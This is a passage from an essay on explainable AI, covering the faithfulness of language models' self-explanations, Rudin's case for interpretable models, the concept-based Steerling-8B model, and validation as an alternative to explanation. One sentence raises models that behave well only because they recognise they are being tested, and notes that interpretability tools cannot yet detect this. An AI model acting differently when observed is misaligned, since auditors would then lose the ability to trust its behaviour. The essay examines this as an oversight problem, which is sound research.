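An explanation could help an observer simply by adding sensible remarks about the subject. To check for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families. The normalized gain for the GPT-5 family was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. For Gemma 3, the figures were 35.0% and 33.2%. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves.

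But little of the benefit depended on such knowledge, since substitute explanations delivered between 88% and 95% of the gain, depending on the family. The observers therefore mostly learned things that another model with the same answer would also have written, such as, perhaps, that a certain kind of chest pain suggests heart disease.

The remaining advantage could also arise without the model having any access to the computation behind a particular prediction. A model that generally gives weight to length of service when it predicts who will resign may also tend to mention it in its explanations. Those explanations would then fit the model's behaviour better than explanations from another source.

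Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this reading in *Would this change your answer?* They built a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts and finds the causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code would produce. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after the system renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

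Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to train two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. One version of each model learned from data about itself, and another learned from data about the other model. The versions trained on the other model predicted its behaviour as well as that model did. Predicting behaviour is a different task from writing an explanation, but the result suggests that an outsider with enough examples can make up for any advantage a model has in predicting itself. Earlier results conflict, and Karvonen and colleagues note that *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) did find privileged access in hint tests.

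### Rewording the request

Self-explanations can also change with the prompt. Teofili and colleagues used three prompts to ask models for scores for each field of a record. One was plain, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third included ten worked examples. They set the temperature, which controls random variation, to 0. For Llama and Claude, the rank correlation between scores from different prompts was often between 0 and 0.5, where 1 means the same order. For ChatGPT-5, it averaged about 0.6.

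These figures probably overstate the effect of wording alone. The prompts differed in content as well as phrasing, and some explanations may have changed along with the answer. A cleaner test would hold the answer fixed, ask for the explanation many times in slightly different words, and count how often the reasons change.

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) comes closer to holding everything else constant, although it concerns models' reports about a task rather than their reasons for an answer. Four models rated how aversive they found a task. Partway through, they could use a tool that added text to the conversation but had no effect on the task. Claude Opus 4.5's average rating fell from 4.00 to 2.55 after it used the tool, and the other three models' ratings also fell.

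An explanation's usefulness may vary less than its wording. Mayne and colleagues gave Qwen 3 32B three prompts, each assigning it a different role, such as diagnosis assistant, physician or cardiologist. The normalized gain stayed between 26.3% and 29.9%. They did not compare the explanations themselves, and two explanations can give different reasons and still help an observer equally.

Sensitivity to wording also complicates tests of faithfulness. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change a model's answer. Deletion tests already have trouble with unfamiliar inputs, and this adds to it, so small effects need to be compared with those of harmless edits. A rise of 64 to 68 points from one sentence is much too large to dismiss as sensitivity to minor changes in wording.

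### Consistent outputs and the process behind them

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests of this kind measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not whether its explanations are faithful, because they compare what the model writes in one situation with what it writes in another. A model could produce its answers and explanations by separate internal processes that usually agree, or use the same process for both and still contradict itself. On this view, consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The existing tests also gave different results when Parcalabescu and Frank ran them on the same 11 open models and five tasks.

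Their own measure, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values to calculate how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of values. If the answer depended on one word and the explanation on another, the score is low. They regard this as a small step towards examining the process behind the answer, but still call it a measure of consistency.

Eftekharizadeh tested whether a model draws on its internal record of the cue when it writes the explanation, even if the text never mentions the cue. One experiment, on Qwen3-1.7B, copied internal states from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This shifted the model's predictions for the next word by 0.194 on the scale used. States copied from a run in which the cue had named a different option shifted them by 0.189. The first result therefore doesn't show that the model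 drew on its record of the cue, because almost any transplant would have had a similar effect, whatever the cue said.

Another experiment found a pattern in the internal states that identified almost perfectly which option the cue had named. Erasing the pattern had no detectable effect on Qwen3-1.7B's explanation. In the model with the largest effect, erasing a pattern fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect. A fourth model passed the test on one measure, but the two edits being compared differed in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes that a causal link is "not established", which leaves open the possibility that one exists. The experiments do show that a model can hold information about the true cause without this being evidence that its explanation uses that information.

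The main reply to Parcalabescu and Frank is that many readers want to predict the model's behaviour and don't need to know its internal process. Accordingly, Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. An applicant who asks whether clearing the arrears would bring approval needs a correct answer, regardless of which internal states produced it.

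Even by this standard, self-explanations did worse than tested ones in the experiments of Teofili and colleagues. They asked the language models for counterfactuals, made the suggested changes to whole fields, and ran the models again. The decision changed in 63% to 81% of cases, compared with 82% to 100% for methods that search by querying the model. Those methods needed far more computation, but a hybrid that used the model's own explanations to choose which fields to test was about as accurate as the full search and needed much less.

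The reply is weakest where nobody can run the relevant comparison, for example when an auditor wants to know whether a model behaved well only because it had recognised a test. Reading the model's internals might help, but the tools are not yet good enough. Karvonen and colleagues gave an observer three tools that translate internal states into words or lists of concepts. The observer's predictions were no better with the tools than from the conversation alone. The tools often picked up both the cause and the behaviour, but one tool's output explicitly linked the two in only 0.6% of the cases where the cause did lead to the behaviour.

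Training may make self-explanations more faithful. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) trained models on one-word explanations selected with the help of a feature-attribution method. Faithfulness improved on all three tasks, and there were signs of improvement on tasks outside the training. However, a model trained this way also learns the attribution method's errors. Karvonen and colleagues had mixed results when they trained models to write longer explanations based on their experiments. The new explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often false.

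## Whether to use an interpretable model, or to rely on testing, instead

The difficulties described so far come from trying to explain a model that people can't read. A lender or hospital could avoid them by using an interpretable model, or it could give up on explanations and rely on tests of whether the system works. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for interpretable models:

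1. An explanation that matched a black-box model everywhere would itself be the model, and nobody would need the original.
2. Any other explanation is therefore wrong for some inputs.
3. Its readers can't tell which inputs those are, so they can trust neither the explanation nor the model.
4. Interpretable models are often just as accurate, especially on data with meaningful features, such as credit records.
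5. Organisations should therefore use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

Rudin accepts that some high-stakes tasks may need a black-box model, but she had not encountered such a task in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and credit.

### Whether a partial explanation has to be wrong

The step from the first premise to the second holds for a surrogate, a simple model meant to copy the black box on every input. If the two agree on 90% of inputs, the surrogate is wrong about the other 10%. But an explanation can cover much less. A counterfactual can leave out almost everything about the model and still be exactly true, so an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong.

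One of Rudin's own examples supports this reply. She describes a lending model with hundreds of rules, any one of which is enough to refuse an applicant. One rule covers applicants who have recently missed a payment and have a high share of overdue accounts. The lender needs to show an applicant only the rule that led to the refusal. If a black box refused everyone who met those two conditions, the same short explanation would be true of it, though the lender would find it harder to prove.

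A true explanation can still be useless because of what it omits. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky produces almost the same saliency map for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". The maps may correctly show which parts of the image the network used, but they don't explain why it assigned one label rather than the other. An explanation has to be simple enough for its audience without losing the model's essential features, a tension that *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) calls the "approximation dilemma". Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, judge an interpretation by its relevance to a particular audience as well as its accuracy.

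### Whether anyone can mark the errors

A lender can find many of a surrogate's errors by running both the surrogate and the black-box model on every application. If the two disagree about 100 of 1,000 applicants, the lender can identify those 100 and withhold the surrogate's explanation from them.

Agreement on the output does not guarantee agreement on the reasons, however. Suppose a risk score depends only on age and is 9 at age 20, 4 at age 30 and 3 at age 40. In the data, everyone in group A is 20 or 40, and everyone in group B is 30. This linear surrogate reproduces every score exactly:

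score = 15 − 0.3 × age − 2 × (member of group B)

It attributes two points to group membership, which the real score doesn't use. The straight line can't fit the bend in the effect of age, so the group term makes up the difference.

Rudin questions ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a linear model in which race mattered even after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. According to Rudin, COMPAS appears to be non-linear and may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. Changing only the race on a file and running COMPAS again would test for direct use of race, but outsiders could not do this.

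The third premise is therefore right about most applicants and defendants, but too strong for lenders and auditors who can query the model. Its last step also doesn't follow, because a hospital may have good evidence from trials that a model works even if every explanation of it is poor.

### How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up

Rudin compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 items of information, with a list of three rules that an algorithm learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for:

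- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The short list predicts no arrest for everyone else. The two methods have similar error rates, but clerical mistakes are less likely with the short list. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

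But COMPAS is an expert-designed model, not a machine-learning one, and Rudin believes people could read it if its owner published it. The comparison shows that a secret score was no better than a simple public one, but it is not evidence about large neural networks. A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO is more relevant. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did as well as black boxes on the data, and an additive model she co-developed won one of the prizes.

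The gap varies across other tabular datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares three black-box models (a random forest, a neural network and XGBoost, which combines many small trees) with logistic regression and a single decision tree on seven datasets. It uses macro F1, which averages performance over the classes and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The better of the two interpretable models scored 0.015 to 0.042 below the best black box on five datasets, and 0.098 and 0.190 below it on the other two.

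Additive models, which fit a separate curve for each feature, can do better than a straight line or a single tree. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the latest ones, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between performance and interpretability. The second paper compared 16 interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines, a kind of additive model, were among the leaders at predicting numbers. No method was consistently best at predicting categories, such as whether a loan should be approved or refused. A lender would therefore have to try several, and the methods that search for the simplest models took much longer to train.

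Additive models lose accuracy when combinations of many features matter, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out. Suppose patients recover only if they take exactly one of two drugs. An additive model gives points for each drug and predicts recovery if the total is above some threshold. The totals for each drug alone add up to the same number as the totals for both drugs and neither drug, so the first two can't both be above the threshold while the other two are below it. Adding a term for the pair solves the problem but makes the model longer.

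Rudin gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models in many fields. When many different models fit the same data about equally well, she calls them the Rashomon set, and this set probably includes a simple model. That is a reason to look for one, but it doesn't guarantee one, as the gap of 0.190 shows.

She adds that readable models help people find and correct problems in the data, a benefit that comparisons on a fixed dataset don't measure. When her team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on the same data. Reading the results and correcting the data improved performance far more.

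Rudin suggests two possible rules for regulators. One would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The other would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable alternatives were. The ban would need a definition of "equally well", since a difference of one percentage point means 1,000 more wrong decisions in 100,000 applications. The reporting rule is the better starting point because the difference in accuracy varies between datasets, and reporting would produce the figures needed to judge each case.

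### Images and text

An interpretable image classifier has to work with parts larger than single pixels, because rules about single pixels would mean nothing to a reader. Rudin describes a prototype network her group developed to identify birds. During training, the network selects typical parts of photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. For a new photograph, it measures how similar each part is to these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. The prototypes are part of the calculation, so nobody has to reconstruct them afterwards. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the black-box networks they were based on.

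Leonelli objects that Rudin wrote when organisations could still choose between an interpretable model and a black box, and that no decision tree can replace a language model. A decision tree can't draft a letter, but an interpretable model can still make some of the decisions that involve a language model. In Leonelli's Bayesian-network design, for example, a language model extracts facts such as income and residency from a benefit claim, and the network works out whether the person is eligible. If the facts are inconsistent, the network prompts the language model to check them. Leonelli regards translating text into facts as the least certain part of the design, and an error there would give a wrong answer even though the derivation was readable.

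### A language model built from concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, changed the language model itself. Their Steerling-8B has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They built it as follows:

1. They had another language model tag 44 million passages of text, then grouped the tags into a library of more than 33,000 concepts, mostly topics.
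2. They trained a classifier to mark which concepts appear in each passage of the training text.
3. They trained Steerling to fill in hidden words, so that it learned to cope with missing text.
4. Before the model's final step, they inserted a module that splits its internal state into labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts that the model learns for itself, and a remainder.

The final step is linear, so the score for each possible next word is a sum:

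score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful if it correctly predicts, within a stated tolerance, what happens when somebody changes the input or a concept (agreement), and if training prepared the model for changes of that kind (validity).

Suppose the word "refused" has a score of 4.4, made up of 2.0 from the concept "debt", 0.5 from "employment", 1.5 from unlabelled concepts and 0.4 from the remainder. Removing "debt" from the sum must lower the score to 2.4, so the concept's contribution exactly matches the effect of removing it. Hiding a word is also a valid test, unlike replacing 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with grey, because words were hidden throughout Steerling's training. Even so, one number per word can't predict the effect of hiding every combination of words, for the same reason that no pair of attributions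 had zero infidelity in the lending model.

The table compares Steerling's average benchmark scores with those of other small open models. Each of the others used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training as Steerling.

| Model | Base version, seven benchmarks | Version trained to follow instructions, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
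| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues emphasise that the base version is within about 10% of the others' average, but the instruction-following version, which is closer to what people use, is 26% below. The models also differ in training data and computation, so neither figure shows how much performance is lost by making a model interpretable.

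For a cleaner comparison, they trained smaller models with and without the concept module on the same data. They conclude that the module makes a model slightly worse, by an amount that does not grow with scale. But Steerling itself did slightly worse than they had predicted from the smaller models, with an error of 2.72 on unseen text against a forecast of 2.61. It is still unknown how much the module would worsen a leading model, which would be far larger.

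The sum also makes the concepts look more transparent than they are. Before instruction training, they accounted for 87.6% of the size of the contributions to each score, but that figure includes unlabelled concepts, which outnumber the labelled ones three to one. Madsen and colleagues considered dropping the remainder but kept it because the model performed much worse without it.

A label can also be incomplete. In their example, a concept called "sports" might also carry information about gender. The attribution would correctly predict the effect of removing the concept, but an auditor who read only the label would miss the bias. In a small study of the library, people rated its labels as a better fit for the associated words than labels written by other people (3.98 against 3.50 out of 5). This supports the choice of names, but doesn't rule out hidden information in the trained model.

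Everything before the concept module remains a black box. Steerling can show that "debt" raised the score for "refused", but not how the model arrived at "debt". Madsen and colleagues say that they guarantee answers only to specified questions and do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

### Where interpretable models meet the same difficulties

A model in a readable form can still be too long to read. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. An additive model with a chart for each of 16 features and each pair of features has 136 charts. Steerling draws on up to 160 concepts for each word.

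The parts of an interpretable model may themselves be opaque. A three-line lending rule explains little if one line uses a score from a credit agency that keeps its method secret. In the bird classifier, an ordinary neural network computes how similar two heads are. *XNNTab* scores close to an ordinary neural network on all seven datasets and is listed as fully interpretable in its own paper's comparison. But it relies on features that a neural network learned, and people can understand those features only through descriptions added afterwards.

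Even when a model is short and its features are clear, someone has to choose what to tell people about its decisions. The two-factor points model in the section on credit was completely readable, but the main reason for the refusal still depended on which reference applicant was chosen. An interpretable model removes doubt about the calculation but not about which comparison matters. Experiments have shown that data scientists misread additive models as well.

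Having many equally accurate models causes another problem. Small changes in the data can produce a completely different decision tree. Rudin considers this an advantage, because experts can choose the tree they find easiest to understand. But a loan applicant may disagree. The lender can show exactly why its tree refused the loan, but another equally accurate tree might have approved it.

### Testing instead of explaining

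Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that medicine should not depend on explanations of individual predictions. In their view, current methods can't assure a doctor that a particular prediction is right, and thorough validation in different hospitals and patient groups is a more direct way to show that a system is safe. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work.

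A trial can measure how well doctors decide with the system's help, including any harm from over-reliance. It can also reveal faults whose cause nobody suspects. Rudin cites a network for detecting pneumonia that had learned to use the word "portable" in X-ray images, a sign of the equipment used. She believes that an interpretable model, or even an explanation, would have exposed the problem. The experiments with hospital tags make it doubtful that a saliency map would have done so. A test at a hospital with different equipment could show a drop in accuracy even if nobody had guessed the cause.

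But an average can hide such a drop. A system that classifies 95% of 10,000 scans correctly could be right on 96% of the 9,500 from familiar machines and only 76% of the 500 from a new one. The hospital would notice only if it reported results separately for each machine. If a system makes no serious errors in 3,000 cases, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 0.1%, provided that future patients resemble those in the trial. The result doesn't show which patients are most at risk, or what will happen when the equipment changes.

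Monitoring can detect a failure after it starts, but not necessarily its cause. During the 2018 California wildfires, a proprietary model from BreezoMeter rated the air as good when several other models showed that it was dangerous. Comparing the models revealed the error, but, as Rudin complains, outsiders could not find out what had gone wrong.

Individuals also can't learn from trials why a system decided as it did. An applicant refused a loan gains little from learning that the lender is right 95% of the time, because the applicant needs to know whether this refusal is among the other 5%. The Court of Justice's 2025 ruling requires the lender to explain how it used that person's data, and a validation report would not include that explanation.

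Models that approve loans are harder to test than models that read medical scans. A hospital can often check a diagnosis against a biopsy or a later scan. A lender finds out whether approved applicants repay, but not whether the people it refused would have done so. It could find out by approving a random sample of them, at the cost of some bad loans. The difficulty of testing strengthens the case for an interpretable model in credit, where the loss of accuracy is often small. A hospital has a better case for a black box if the system has done well in trials on patients like its own and staff keep checking its results.
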